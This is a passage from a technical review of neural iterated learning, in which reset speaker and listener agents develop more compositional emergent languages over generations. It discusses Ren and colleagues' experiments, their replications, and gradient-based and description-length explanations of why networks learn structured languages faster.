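Ren and colleagues tested what happens without training the listener separately by tracking the expected ρ of the speaker's language through the third and sixth generations of a run. In the normal version, the speaker trained for 1,000 iterations, the listener for 400, and then both played for 1,600. In the other version, the listener got no separate training, and the two played for 2,000 iterations to make up for it. Without that training, ρ began to fall as soon as play started. The speaker's reward depends on the listener's choices. An untrained listener chooses arbitrarily,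 so some messages are rewarded by accident and others are not, and the speaker changes its language in response.

The step may help without being necessary. Guo and colleagues omitted it, and their languages still became more compositional for two of the three ways they presented the bags. They report only one run per condition, though they say the languages varied little across their exploratory runs. They also trained the speaker with the smooth approximation to discrete symbols, which gives it more informative feedback than a reward of 0 or 1.

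### Playing and transmitting

In the interacting phase, both agents play the game and learn by REINFORCE, for 4,000 rounds per generation in the main experiment. At the start, the speaker is roughly trained and the listener more or less understands it. By the end, the pair plays almost perfectly. The game is meant to prevent degenerate languages. A language with few words is easy to learn, and its ρ can be fairly high (0.5 for the colour-only code in the four-object world), so learning alone could push the chain towards one. This happened to the people who passed on a language without using it to communicate. In the game, a message that several objects share earns a reward less often, and the agents learn only from rounds that earned one.

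Ren and colleagues tested this in two deliberately unfavourable set-ups. In one, every new speaker first learned a language that used the same message for all objects, and only then learned from $D$. In the other, they also added object-message pairs from that language to $D$ until those pairs made up more than half of it. In both, ρ and held-out accuracy stayed far above those of agents that were never reset.

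The game is less effective at removing the last few ambiguities. Suppose two of the 64 objects share a message and the listener chooses among 15 candidates. The listener has to guess only when one of the two is the target and the other is also a candidate, so the shared message causes about one loss in 288 rounds. This puts little pressure on the agents to invent a new word. Ren and colleagues show a final language in which "eb" still means both a green circle and a green triangle.

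How the speaker chooses its messages also matters here, and the paper describes this in two ways. The REINFORCE formula assumes that the speaker samples each message according to its probabilities, but in an appendix, it sends the most probable one. Taken literally, the second version would keep the speaker from trying alternatives, and an ambiguous message could go away only if updates on other objects, or the entropy bonus, changed the speaker's probabilities enough.

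In the transmitting phase, the program shows objects to the speaker and saves the object-message pairs as the new $D$. The listener is not involved. The speaker samples its messages this time, so if its probability is split between two messages for an object, both enter $D$ in proportion to their probabilities. Only these pairs are kept after the next reset.

### One generation of a four-object language

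An imaginary run in the world of two colours and two shapes shows how the phases work together. Suppose the previous generation left the holistic language from the earlier example, where the second letter gives the shape and the first follows no simple rule. The new speaker quickly gets the second letter right for every object, but it has to memorise the first letter object by object.

Suppose the program has drawn the blue box least often when training stops. The two objects that share an attribute with it, the red box and the blue circle, both have messages beginning with "a". Each update on either object also makes the speaker more likely to begin its message for the blue box with "a", so that message is now "aa" instead of "ba".

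| Object | Stored pairs | After the speaker's training | After the game, outcome 1 | After the game, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | ba | aa | aa | ba |
| red box | aa | aa | ba | aa |
| blue circle | ab | ab | ab | ab |
| red circle | bb | bb | bb | bb |
| ρ | −0.5 | 0.34 | 1 | −0.5 |

This mistake raises ρ from −0.5 to 0.34, but it also gives both boxes the same name. The listener trains on the new speaker's messages and learns to associate "aa" with both boxes. With two candidates, the speaker and listener win 11 games in 12 and can't do better until the boxes have different names.

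The only unused message is "ba". If the speaker tries it for the red box and the listener happens to choose correctly, the reward makes both choices more likely, and the language may end up compositional. If they first succeed with "ba" for the blue box instead, they may go back to the old language. The game rewards both outcomes equally, but the networks may still be more likely to reach the compositional one, because the speaker already begins its message for the red circle with *b*.

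If the agents settle on the compositional language, the transmitting phase stores it, and the next speaker has a much easier language to learn. If they keep the old one, that generation has gained nothing, but the next speaker will make its own mistakes, which give the chain another chance to become compositional.

### Why expected ρ should not fall

Ren and colleagues generalise this into an argument that ρ should rise, or at least not fall, from one generation to the next. They treat the speaker as a probability distribution over languages. The probability of a language $L$ is the product, over all $N$ objects, of the probability that the speaker sends the message that $L$ assigns to that object:

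$$P(L) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(m_n \mid x_n).$$

They assume that an untrained speaker gives each of the $M$ possible messages the same probability, so every language starts at $(1/M)^N$, or 1 in 256 in the four-object world. The expected ρ is the average ρ of all languages, weighted by these probabilities. (Strictly, this requires some value for languages with a single message, where ρ is undefined.)

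Write $\rho_{D_i}$ for the expected ρ of the pairs that generation $i$ learns from, and $\rho_{\text{learned}}$ and $\rho_{\text{played}}$ for the speaker's expected ρ after the learning and interacting phases. The argument has three steps:

$$\rho_{\text{learned}} \ge \rho_{D_i}, \qquad \rho_{\text{played}} = \rho_{\text{learned}}, \qquad \rho_{D_{i+1}} = \rho_{\text{played}}.$$

Together they give $\rho_{D_{i+1}} \ge \rho_{D_i}$.

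The inequality for learning is an assumption, and the rest of the argument depends on it. It is based on the hypothesis that networks learn high-ρ languages faster, but Ren and colleagues concede that it is "not a strict corollary" and claim only that it is very likely to hold if $I_a$ is suitable. As a fallback, they point out that a speaker trained for very long would copy $D_i$ perfectly, which makes the two sides equal, so ρ would neither fall nor rise. The inequality also cannot hold for every language. If the stored language already has a ρ of 1, a speaker that stops early can at best match it, and most copying mistakes will lower ρ. The chain should therefore level off somewhat below 1, where the gains from learning balance the mistakes.

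Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, recalls trying to derive the preference for compositional languages from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a classical measure of how flexible a class of models is, but such theories could not adequately describe how the networks behaved during training. The theory is firmer for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) derives exact equations for how these networks learn over successive generations. Compositional structure took several generations to emerge, and the resulting network could outperform a single network that stopped training at the best possible moment. This supports repeating the reset instead of timing one stop well, though resetting worked only in networks with more than one layer.

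How the agents see the objects also matters for this step. Guo and colleagues found that ρ rose over the generations when the speaker saw the number of each kind of object as a one-hot vector, or saw a picture of the objects, but not when it received the same objects as an unordered collection. They attribute this to the listener, which did not learn compositional languages fastest with that input. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) report a related limit, that iterated learning refines the language but cannot uncover regularity in the input features.

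The equality for the interacting phase is also an assumption. The reasoning is that compositional and holistic languages are both unambiguous, so the game favours neither. But the game also removes ambiguous languages, and according to a footnote in the paper, this may change the expected ρ, though not toward any particular value. In the four-object example, the average ρ falls from 0.34 to 0.25 after the game if the two outcomes are equally likely, and stays level only if the compositional outcome has a probability of about 56%.

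Ren and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. With an untrained listener, ρ falls during play, and in agents that are never reset, play alone raises it at first. The argument would still hold without exact equality, as long as play does not lower ρ by more than learning raises it, but nothing in the argument guarantees that.

The equality for transmission is the least doubtful of the three, because the stored pairs are a sample of the speaker's messages. With enough pairs, their expected ρ will be close to the speaker's.

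Iterated learning does not always raise ρ. In a chain of Bayesian samplers, the languages converge to the learners' prior, so if the chain starts from a compositional language and the prior puts most of its weight on unstructured ones, the expected ρ falls. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are far from idealised Bayesian learners, so this convergence result does not refute Ren and colleagues' argument. But it does mean that any steady rise in ρ has to come from how networks learn when training stops early.

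### A limit on steps instead of examples

The participants who learned the alien language saw 14 of its 27 pictures and had to make up labels for the rest, whereas a NIL speaker can see the whole language. Guo and colleagues store 2,000 pairs for at most 36 different bags and state that there is "no data bottleneck" in their version. They instead limit the number of updates, which they set high enough for a speaker to learn a predefined compositional language completely. The same limit applies to whatever language the previous generation passed on, so a language that takes longer to learn is learned incompletely.

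In both kinds of bottleneck, the learner fills gaps by generalising from what it has learned. A learner that never sees a word can recover it only if the word follows from a pattern, however long it trains, whereas more training lets it memorise a word it has seen. With a limit on training steps, the experimenter can therefore weaken the bottleneck gradually, or remove it, without changing the data.

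The drawback is that the number of updates has to be tuned. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reuse the three phases for a system that answers questions about images, and they also limit the number of updates. After too few updates, the new network may waste the interacting phase relearning general rules, and after too many it picks up its predecessor's idiosyncrasies. For stability, they also train the network that plays the listener's role on the new network's output before the two learn together.

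NIL may sometimes combine the two limits. In the main text, Ren and colleagues have the speaker name all objects in the transmitting phase, but in the appendix the program picks objects at random. They set $I_s$ to 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. If each round stores a single random object, 100 rounds would miss about 13 of the 64 objects on average, and the next speaker would have to guess the messages for those objects, as Kirby's learners did.

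According to Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, most applications of iterated learning in deep learning limit how much information a learner can extract from its examples instead of how many examples it sees. In their own method, the new speaker doesn't have to reproduce the old speaker's messages, as long as the old listener reconstructs the same image from either speaker's messages.

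## What resetting both agents achieved in the original experiments

Ren and colleagues tested neural iterated learning in the world of eight colours and eight shapes, over 80 generations. They compared four versions: a new speaker and a new listener in every generation, only a new speaker, only a new listener, and no replacement. The trend was the same in all 10 runs, each from a different random starting point.

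The versions with and without resets ended up playing the game about equally well, so accuracy alone gives no reason to reset the agents. Agents without resets learned to play almost perfectly and stayed at that level. The versions with resets lost accuracy at the start of each generation, because a new agent can't learn everything from the stored pairs, but they recovered before the generation ended.

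The value of ρ was lowest without resets, at about 0.3, and each of the three kinds of reset raised it. Ren and colleagues also calculated from the speaker's probabilities how likely the speaker was to be using a language in each range of ρ. Without resets, languages with a ρ below 0.4 dominated throughout the run, and those above 0.8 never had more than a small share of the probability. With both agents reset, the probability gradually concentrated on languages with a high ρ.

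### Objects the agents had never seen

In a second set of runs, the researchers withheld some of the 64 objects from training and then had the agents play the game with those objects. The table shows the agents' accuracy on them.

| Objects withheld | Both reset | Speaker only | Listener only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.847 | 0.598 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| 16 | 0.755 | 0.280 | 0.152 | 0.132 |
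| 32 | 0.558 | 0.210 | 0.116 | 0.102 |

All four versions won at least 94% of rounds on the objects they had trained with. With 8 objects withheld, the version without resets and the version that reset both agents each generation had the same training score, 0.986. But on the withheld objects, the version without resets did little better than guessing. Ren and colleagues ran experiments with 5 and 15 candidates, where random guessing wins 20% and 7% of rounds, respectively.

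Even the best version is far from perfect when 32 of the 64 objects are withheld. If the researchers chose those 32 at random, the remaining objects almost certainly included every colour and every shape, so a perfectly regular language would have had a name for each withheld object. Either the agents' languages were not that regular, or the networks did not reliably apply the rules to new combinations.

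The table doesn't show the spread between runs, but in related tests with 8 to 72 symbols, the spread in held-out accuracy was as large as 0.16. The small differences between resetting only the listener and resetting neither agent therefore mean little, while the advantage of resetting both is much too large to be noise.

Resetting the speaker evidently matters more than resetting the listener. Ren and colleagues had expected this, since the speaker's messages are what one generation passes to the next. But they caution that the two agents also train differently, the speaker on stored pairs and the listener on rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which agent is reset.

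It is less obvious why a new speaker alone does so much worse than two new agents. One possible reason is that the old listener, unlike a new one, still understands the old language. If the new speaker regularises an irregular name, the old listener may misunderstand it, and the rewards then push the speaker back to the irregular name.

Ren and colleagues also randomly varied how long each agent trained and found a correlation of 0.928 between ρ and held-out accuracy. Some of these runs trained the speaker for as few as 60 steps, which is too few for the game to work, and a failed game lowers both ρ and accuracy. The correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between languages that worked and languages that failed.

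### How long the new speaker should train

The central setting in neural iterated learning is how many steps a new speaker trains on its predecessor's pairs. Ren and colleagues tried ten values between 100 and 8,000. The table shows eight of them, with game success averaged over the last ten generations and ρ averaged separately over the first ten and the last ten.

| Speaker's training steps | Game success | ρ, generations 1–10 | ρ, generations 71–80 |
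|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 200 | 0.828 | 0.429 | 0.706 |
| 400 | 0.928 | 0.452 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.951 | 0.483 | 0.886 |
| 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.575 | 0.935 |
| 2,000 | 0.952 | 0.566 | 0.936 |
| 3,000 | 0.956 | 0.494 | 0.929 |
| 8,000 | 0.949 | 0.443 | 0.837 |

With 100 steps, the speaker sees each of the 64 objects between one and two times on average. That is too little to learn the old language, and a single generation is too short for the agents to invent a new one. The next reset then erases whatever they developed. The final language barely works, and its ρ of 0.203 is lower than that of agents without resets, so replacing agents does not help by itself.

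With 8,000 steps, the speaker sees each object about 125 times and copies more of the irregular names, so each generation gains less. The effect is clearest early on, when ρ averages 0.443, compared with 0.575 for 1,500 steps. The chain still reaches 0.837 by the end because small gains add up over 80 generations.

Training the speaker for too few steps is a more serious error than training it for too many. Any length between 400 and 8,000 steps gave a final ρ above 0.83, but cutting 400 steps to 100 ruined the language. An experimenter who is unsure should therefore train the speaker for longer, even though progress will be slower.

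The listener's training length matters less. Ren and colleagues varied it from 10 to 800 batches and recommend 100 to 200, mainly because ρ rises fastest in that range. In the first ten generations, ρ averaged 0.591 with 120 batches and 0.415 with 10. But the final ρ was between 0.880 and 0.937 for every length, and it was higher with 10 batches (0.927) than with 200 (0.888). These results don't show that the listener could do without separate training, because even 10 batches amount to 640 games at the paper's batch size of 64.

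### Reading two final languages

Ren and colleagues print the full languages from two runs, one without resets and one in which both agents were new in every generation. Here are the names of the same twenty objects in both languages. The language from the run without resets comes first and has a ρ of 0.23.

| | Blue | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | aa | fh | cg | ha |
| Circle | da | df | fa | dh |
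| Triangle | gc | ff | gg | ge |
| Star | ad | fd | dg | ce |
| Capsule | aa | dd | dg | de |

The full language is partly systematic. Seven of the eight red objects have names ending in *g*, and six of the eight blue ones have names beginning with *a*. But the language marks red at the end of the message and blue at the beginning, so learning how it marks one doesn't help with the other. Several names are also ambiguous. "Aa" can mean a blue box or a blue capsule, and "fh" can mean a green box or a white capsule, which share neither color nor shape.

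The second language, from the run with resets, has a ρ of 0.93.

| | Blue | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | aa | ea | da | ha |
| Circle | ab | eb | db | hb |
| Triangle | ae | eb | de | he |
| Star | ac | ec | dc | dh |
| Capsule | ah | eh | hc | hh |

The first letter gives the colour (*a* for blue, *e* for green, *d* for red, *h* for yellow) and the second gives the shape. Of the 64 names, 61 follow this rule, and all three exceptions are in the excerpt. The green triangle should be "ee" but shares "eb" with the green circle. The yellow star should be "hc" and the red capsule "dh", but their names are swapped.

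The swap does not hurt the agents' performance, because each name still belongs to only one object. It is also hard to undo during play, because if the speaker corrected only one name, the star and the capsule would share a name until it corrected the other.

The language with resets has 63 different names, compared with 44 in the one without. Ren and colleagues report that all versions reached a high number of different messages and conclude that the game filters out ambiguity efficiently. At least in this run, that slightly overstates how well the agents without resets did.

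### Larger vocabularies and longer messages

These two languages use eight symbols and two positions, exactly what a compositional code for 64 objects needs. Extra symbols or positions make it easier for the agents to find an irregular code that works. For instance, 72 symbols and two positions give 5,184 possible messages for 64 objects. Ren and colleagues tried six vocabulary sizes with two and three positions, resetting both agents each time.

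| Symbols | ρ, two positions | Held-out accuracy, two positions | ρ, three positions | Held-out accuracy, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.712 | 0.804 |
| 12 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.677 |
| 16 | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.866 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
| 40 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.867 |
| 72 | 0.793 | 0.828 | 0.780 | 0.900 |

Agents without resets had a ρ of about 0.3 and a held-out accuracy of roughly 15%, so resets helped in every setting. With two positions, ρ fell steadily as the vocabulary grew. Progress also slowed. The average ρ first passed 0.85 in generation 9 with 8 symbols and generation 68 with 40, and it never passed 0.85 with 72.

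Ren and colleagues suggest that three positions do worse because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length. That can't be the whole explanation, because with three positions the lowest ρ occurs with the smallest vocabulary. Part of the drop could come from the measure, which is lower for a language that uses two letters for one attribute. But a perfectly regular code that spelled the colour with two letters and the shape with one would still have a ρ of about 0.94 in this world, so the languages must also contain irregularities.

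Across the twelve settings in this table, the correlation between average ρ and average held-out accuracy is only about 0.25, compared with 0.928 in the runs with different training lengths. For example, the three-position language with 72 symbols does better on new objects than most languages with a higher ρ. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the twelve averages cover a narrow range and results vary a good deal between runs, but the averages do suggest that ρ predicts little about held-out accuracy once the agents have a fairly regular language.

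### Repeating the experiment

These results all come from one small world with two attributes, which the agents receive already separated, and one kind of network, an LSTM with 128 hidden units. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, some more independently than others.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, used Ren and colleagues' code and default settings, with 64 objects, eight symbols, two positions and no withheld objects. They trained agents with and without iterated learning, using five random seeds, and then sampled 50 messages per object from the speaker. Their score compares the number of bits needed to describe the objects before and after the messages are known. The lowest possible score, 1, means that the messages save no bits because their link to the objects is arbitrary.

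The languages scored 1 without iterated learning and higher with it, and ρ ranked the two conditions in the same order. A score of 1 rates the languages without iterated learning lower than ρ does, since even the printed language without resets has partial patterns, such as the *g* that ends messages for red objects. Patterns that weak may take as many bits to describe as they save. The result confirms the effect with new random seeds and a very different measure, but re-running the same code can't show whether the effect depends on the world or the network.

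In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Exploring the Evolution of Multi-Agent Emergent Languages through Neural Iterated Learning*, Hu and Dai (2024) built their own version of the algorithm for 64 objects, and ρ passed 0.8 within 20 generations. They show one language from a run with 58 available symbols. The first symbol of each name always gives the object's colour. The second symbol is less reliable and matches the usual one for that kind of object in 46 of the 64 cases. Two pairs of objects share a name, and one pair is the red watch and the red car.

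Hu and Dai also replaced the LSTM with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler recurrent network. After 20 generations, the GRU agents won only about half of their games, compared with more than 90% for the LSTM agents. The GRU agents improved later but never became stable. Longer messages also reduced success, to about 80% with ten symbols per message. REINFORCE led to a higher ρ than the smooth approximation to discrete symbols. Their replication supports the original result for the original design, but suggests that the design was favourable.

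*Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (Perkins, 2021) reports the least encouraging results, from a different design. Each agent had a speaking network and a listening network, both built from GRUs. The teacher named 40% of the training objects, and the student trained both its networks on these names. The student then practised alone, encoding objects into messages and decoding the messages back into objects. Without this practice, the language collapsed until nearly all objects had the same name. Removing duplicate names from the training data, which had prevented such a collapse in chains of people, barely helped.

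Perkins used much larger worlds than Ren and colleagues, one with two attributes of 33 values each (1,089 objects) and one with five attributes of 10 values each (100,000 objects). Each language passed through five generations, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| World and training method | ρ without → with iterated learning | Held-out accuracy without → with iterated learning |
|---|---|---|
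| 1,089 objects, smooth approximation | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
| 1,089 objects, REINFORCE | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.39 → 0.52 |
| 100,000 objects, smooth approximation | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| 100,000 objects, REINFORCE | 0.17 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.45 |

Iterated learning raised ρ slightly every time, but held-out accuracy fell in the larger world. Perkins suggests that the speaking network may have become more compositional while the listening network's understanding became less so.

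The increase in ρ from 0.23 to 0.30 is larger than it seems. The messages had six positions but only four symbols, so a regular code would have to spell each of the 33 values with three symbols. Even a perfectly regular code of this kind, with the spellings chosen at random, would have a ρ of only about 0.4 on Perkins's measure. Four symbols in six positions also allow only 4,096 different messages, so in the world of 100,000 objects no code made of discrete symbols could give each object its own name.

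These limits make it hard to say how much the size of the world, the type of network or the narrow channel explains the gap between Perkins's languages and those of Ren and colleagues. The number of generations may also matter, although in Perkins's experiments with images the gains levelled off after two or three. Results can also vary between runs of the same design. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, whose agents describe physical properties of objects in videos, 54% of 80 runs with iterated learning produced a compositional language, compared with 20% without it.

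## Why neural networks learn structured languages faster

Neural iterated learning assumes that networks have an inductive bias that makes them learn compositional languages faster than irregular ones. A speaker whose training stops early should then end up with a more structured language than its teacher's. This assumption is about how a single network learns, so researchers can test it without playing games or replacing agents.

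### Teaching languages of a fixed ρ

Ren and colleagues taught ready-made languages to untrained speakers and, separately, to untrained listeners. One language was perfectly compositional, with ρ = 1. They made another, with ρ = 0.21, by shuffling the messages of a compositional language. The shuffle was probably partial, since assigning 64 messages at random gives values of ρ centered on zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The languages with ρ between 0.21 and 1 came from intermediate generations of neural iterated learning.

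Both agents learned faster when the language had a higher ρ. In the same experiment, the speaker's ρ temporarily rose above that of a low-ρ teacher, which suggests that the bias affects the order of learning more than the final result.

The intermediate languages are weaker evidence than the two extremes. They were produced by earlier networks of the same kind, in runs that favour languages such networks learn quickly, so they may be easy to learn for reasons that ρ doesn't measure. Some of these languages may also have given the same name to several objects, which makes a language easier to learn.

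### How one update affects other objects

The speaker uses the same parameters for every object. An update that makes it more likely to begin its message for a blue circle with *a* therefore also changes its output for similar inputs, such as a blue box. Ren and colleagues argue that these side effects mostly help the speaker learn a compositional language and often hinder it in learning a holistic one.

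This is clearest in the four-object world with a linear learner, the simplest kind of network. It has one weight for each of the inputs blue, red, box and circle. To choose a letter for an object, it adds the weights of the object's two attributes. A positive sum favours *b* and a negative sum favours *a*. All weights start at zero, so both letters are equally likely at first.

An update on an object changes only the weights of its two attributes. An update that moves the object's sum by one unit also moves the sum of any object that shares one attribute by half a unit, and leaves the sum of the object that shares neither unchanged. The table shows how one update on each of the four objects affects the first letter for the blue circle, which should be *a* in both the compositional and the holistic language from the earlier example.

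| Update on | Compositional language | Holistic language |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 1 towards *a* | 1 towards *a* |
| blue box | ½ towards *a* | ½ towards *b* |
| red circle | ½ towards *b* | ½ towards *b* |
| red box | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 towards *a* | 0 |

In the holistic language, the updates cancel for the other three objects as well, so the gradient over all four objects is zero and the learner makes no progress on this letter. More training wouldn't help, because for a linear learner a zero gradient means that no other weights would do better than guessing.

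The problematic letter is *b* for the blue box and the red circle and *a* for the other two objects. This pattern is an exclusive-or of colour and shape, so neither colour nor shape alone carries any information about the letter.

Each of the 16 holistic languages has exactly one such letter. In an unambiguous language for four objects, each position must have *a* for two objects and *b* for the other two. The three ways to divide the objects into pairs are by colour, by shape, and by the exclusive-or of the two. The two positions must use different divisions, since otherwise some objects would share a name. Compositional languages use colour and shape, while holistic languages use the exclusive-or and either colour or shape. A linear learner therefore learns one letter of a holistic language as easily as a letter of a compositional language, but never learns the exclusive-or letter.

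This also explains why ρ rises and then falls during training. An untrained speaker is equally likely to use any message for any object, so its average ρ is 0, leaving out languages with a single message. If the speaker then learns the second letter of the holistic language, which gives the shape, but still guesses the first, there are 16 equally likely results, with an average ρ of 0.36. Once it has memorised the first letter too, its ρ is −0.5, the same as its teacher's. If training stops at the middle stage, the speaker's expected ρ is well above its teacher's.

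A network with hidden layers can learn an exclusive-or, but it must first develop a feature that combines the two attributes. In larger worlds, the languages also differ in how much training on one object helps with others. With eight colours and eight shapes, for example, there are eight blue objects. In a compositional language, their messages all have the same letter for blue, so updates on them reinforce each other, whereas in an arbitrary language their messages have a mixture of letters and many of the updates conflict.

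Ren and colleagues make a similar argument for the listener. Learning that "ab" means the blue circle should also raise the scores of similar messages paired with similar objects, such as "aa" with the blue box and "bb" with the red circle. Both pairs are correct in the compositional language, but only the second is correct in the holistic one. This argument is looser, because the same update would also raise the scores of wrong pairs, such as "aa" with the red circle.

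### Timing all 256 languages

The four-object world has only 256 possible languages, and Ren and Danica Sutherland trained a network on each one in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (2024). They used the same initial parameters and settings every time, so only the language could cause differences in learning speed. The network had three hidden layers and produced both letters at once. Ren's 2025 thesis presents the results.

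They measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve, which is small when the error falls quickly, and compared it with the length of each language's description. To get this length, they wrote each language as a grammar, following the 2015 study of compression and communication, and compressed it with Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes.

The networks learned the four languages that use only one message fastest, and they learned compositional languages faster than holistic ones. Ren and Sutherland repeated the experiment with other inputs, networks and optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes). The table gives the correlations of training time with description length and with ρ. If networks learn simpler languages faster, the first correlation should be positive and the second negative.

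| Input and network | Optimiser | Description length | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, plain network | SGD | 0.65 | −0.71 |
| One-hot, plain network | Adam | 0.66 | −0.57 |
| One-hot with an unused value per attribute, plain network | SGD | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| One-hot with an unused value per attribute, plain network | Adam | 0.57 | −0.64 |
| Images, plain network | SGD | 0.69 | −0.59 |
| Images, plain network | Adam | 0.54 | −0.67 |
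| Images, ResNet | SGD | 0.67 | −0.26 |
| Images, ResNet | Adam | −0.51 | 0.04 |

SGD is ordinary gradient descent, while Adam adjusts the size of each parameter's steps to its recent gradients. A ResNet (a type of network widely used for images) trained with Adam learned languages faster when their descriptions were longer, the opposite of what the account predicts.

Ren calls this the one exceptional case and leaves it for future work. However, these figures are for networks trained with cross-entropy. When Ren and Sutherland trained the ResNet with SGD and squared error, the correlation with description length also disappeared (p = 0.82), so the preference for simple languages does not hold for all neural networks.

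The correlations are also weaker evidence about compositionality than they seem. Of the 256 languages, 232 give the same message to at least two objects, so the correlations mostly reflect how much easier ambiguous languages are to learn. Only the other 24 allow a comparison of compositional and holistic languages. Ren makes that comparison with the learning curves for the default setting, and the result matches the account's prediction.

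### What the input and the architecture contribute

The gradient argument relies on the blue box and the blue circle sharing an input unit. If each of the four objects had its own unit instead (1000 for the blue box, 0100 for the red box, and so on), an update on one object would not change the linear learner's output for the others, and an exclusive-or would be as easy to learn as any other pattern.

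Hidden layers would not change this, as long as the initial weights for every input unit are drawn from the same distribution. Swapping the input units of the blue box and the red box turns the compositional language of the example into the holistic one. The two units are interchangeable before training, so the network must learn both languages equally fast on average. If the speaker picked one of four whole messages from a list instead of producing two letters, the messages would have no parts in common, and the network would again learn both languages equally fast on average.

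The networks' preference for compositional languages is therefore a preference for messages whose parts follow the input features. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied those features by encoding colour and shape separately. This fits Jarvis and colleagues' finding that iterated learning cannot uncover regularity in the input features. Ren and Sutherland used images that did not separate the attributes as neatly, but a plain network still learned simpler languages faster. One reason may be that images of objects with the same shape or colour have many similar pixel values.

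### The length of a description

Some researchers explain the same preference in terms of description length. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) notes that compositional and holistic languages convey the same information, since both give each object its own message. An objective that rewards only information therefore cannot favour one over the other. The languages differ in how briefly one can state the rule that connects objects and messages.

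Kolmogorov complexity measures how complex a language is by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a compositional language with as many symbols as values and as many positions as attributes, the program only has to specify which position stands for which attribute and which symbol stands for which value. With eight colours and eight shapes, there are 2 ways to order the attributes and 8! ways to assign symbols to the values of each. That makes 2 × (8!)² possible languages, and specifying one takes log₂ of that number, about 32 bits. An arbitrary one-to-one language can pair the 64 objects with the 64 messages in any of 64! ways, so specifying one takes about 296 bits.

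Only a small fraction of irregular languages have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2²⁸⁶ programs shorter than 286 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 64! one-to-one languages can have a description that short. Partly regular languages lie between the two extremes.

The 2023 paper gives looser upper bounds than these counts, and its formula for compositional languages contains an error. For $m$ attributes with $v$ values each, the formula is $v \log_2 v + m \log_2 m$, which comes to 26 bits for the 64 objects. That is enough to distinguish only about 67 million languages, but there are 3.3 billion compositional ones. Each attribute needs its own permutation of values, so the first term should be $m\,v \log_2 v$, which makes the bound 50 bits. The bound for an arbitrary language is 384 bits, so the conclusion still holds.

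This argument becomes stronger as the world grows. In the four-object world, singling out one of the 8 compositional languages takes 3 bits, and singling out one of the 24 unambiguous ones takes 4.6 bits. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, and choosing a different one could easily outweigh such a small gap. With one way of writing grammars, Ren and colleagues (2023) need 43 characters for a compositional language in this world and 56 for a holistic one. The gradient argument doesn't depend on the programming language, because it concerns what happens in the network during training.

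### Why repeated learning strengthens a weak preference

A short description does not by itself make a language easy for a network to learn. The 2023 paper therefore adds a mathematical model of repeated learning, based on work by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020). A learner fits a set of labels, with a penalty for functions that are not smooth. The next learner fits the predictions of the first, and so on. One can split the labels into components that do not affect each other, and each generation multiplies component $j$ by

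$$\frac{d_j}{c + d_j},$$

where $c$ is a positive number that comes from the penalty and $d_j$ is large for components that the learner represents easily. Every component shrinks, but the easy ones shrink more slowly.

In the four-object world, a letter has four components: how much more common *b* is than *a* overall, its dependence on colour, its dependence on shape, and its dependence on the exclusive-or of the two. If the learner measures the similarity of two objects as the square of the number of attributes they share, then $d_j$ is 6 for the constant component, 4 for colour and for shape, and 2 for the exclusive-or. With $c = 2$, the following fractions remain.

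| Component | 1 generation | 5 generations | 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Colour or shape | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

After one generation, dependence on colour is a third stronger than dependence on the exclusive-or. After ten, it is about 18 times stronger. Repeated resets could turn a small preference into a large one in this way. But all the components shrink with each generation, and the constant one lasts longest. Ren and colleagues conclude that too many rounds of relearning would leave a trivial solution, so the learners also need a task that makes them tell the objects apart.

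They also argue that fewer active components force the learner to reuse rules. With two attributes of four values each, memorising the language takes 16 entries, one per object, while a compositional language takes 9 (one rule for combining the parts and eight for the values). This step is more of an analogy than a proof, because the model keeps whatever the learner represents easily, and that amounts to reusable rules only if the learner treats objects that share an attribute as similar.

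The teacher in the model also passes on exact numerical predictions, whereas agents pass on letters. Suppose a teacher has only partly learned an exclusive-or and gives the correct letter a probability of 60%. If it always sends its most probable letter, the student sees only correct letters. If it samples, 40% of the letters are wrong, and the student is more likely to learn the letters that fit what it has learned about similar objects. In an image task, the 2023 study found that performance on new combinations was much worse when the teacher passed on its most probable labels instead of sampled ones. Students also learned labels faster when the teacher was more confident about them.

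### A measure based on learning

Elmoznino and colleagues use description length to define compositionality itself. If $Z$ is the list of objects and $W$ the list of messages for them, the compositionality of the language is

$$C = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}.$$

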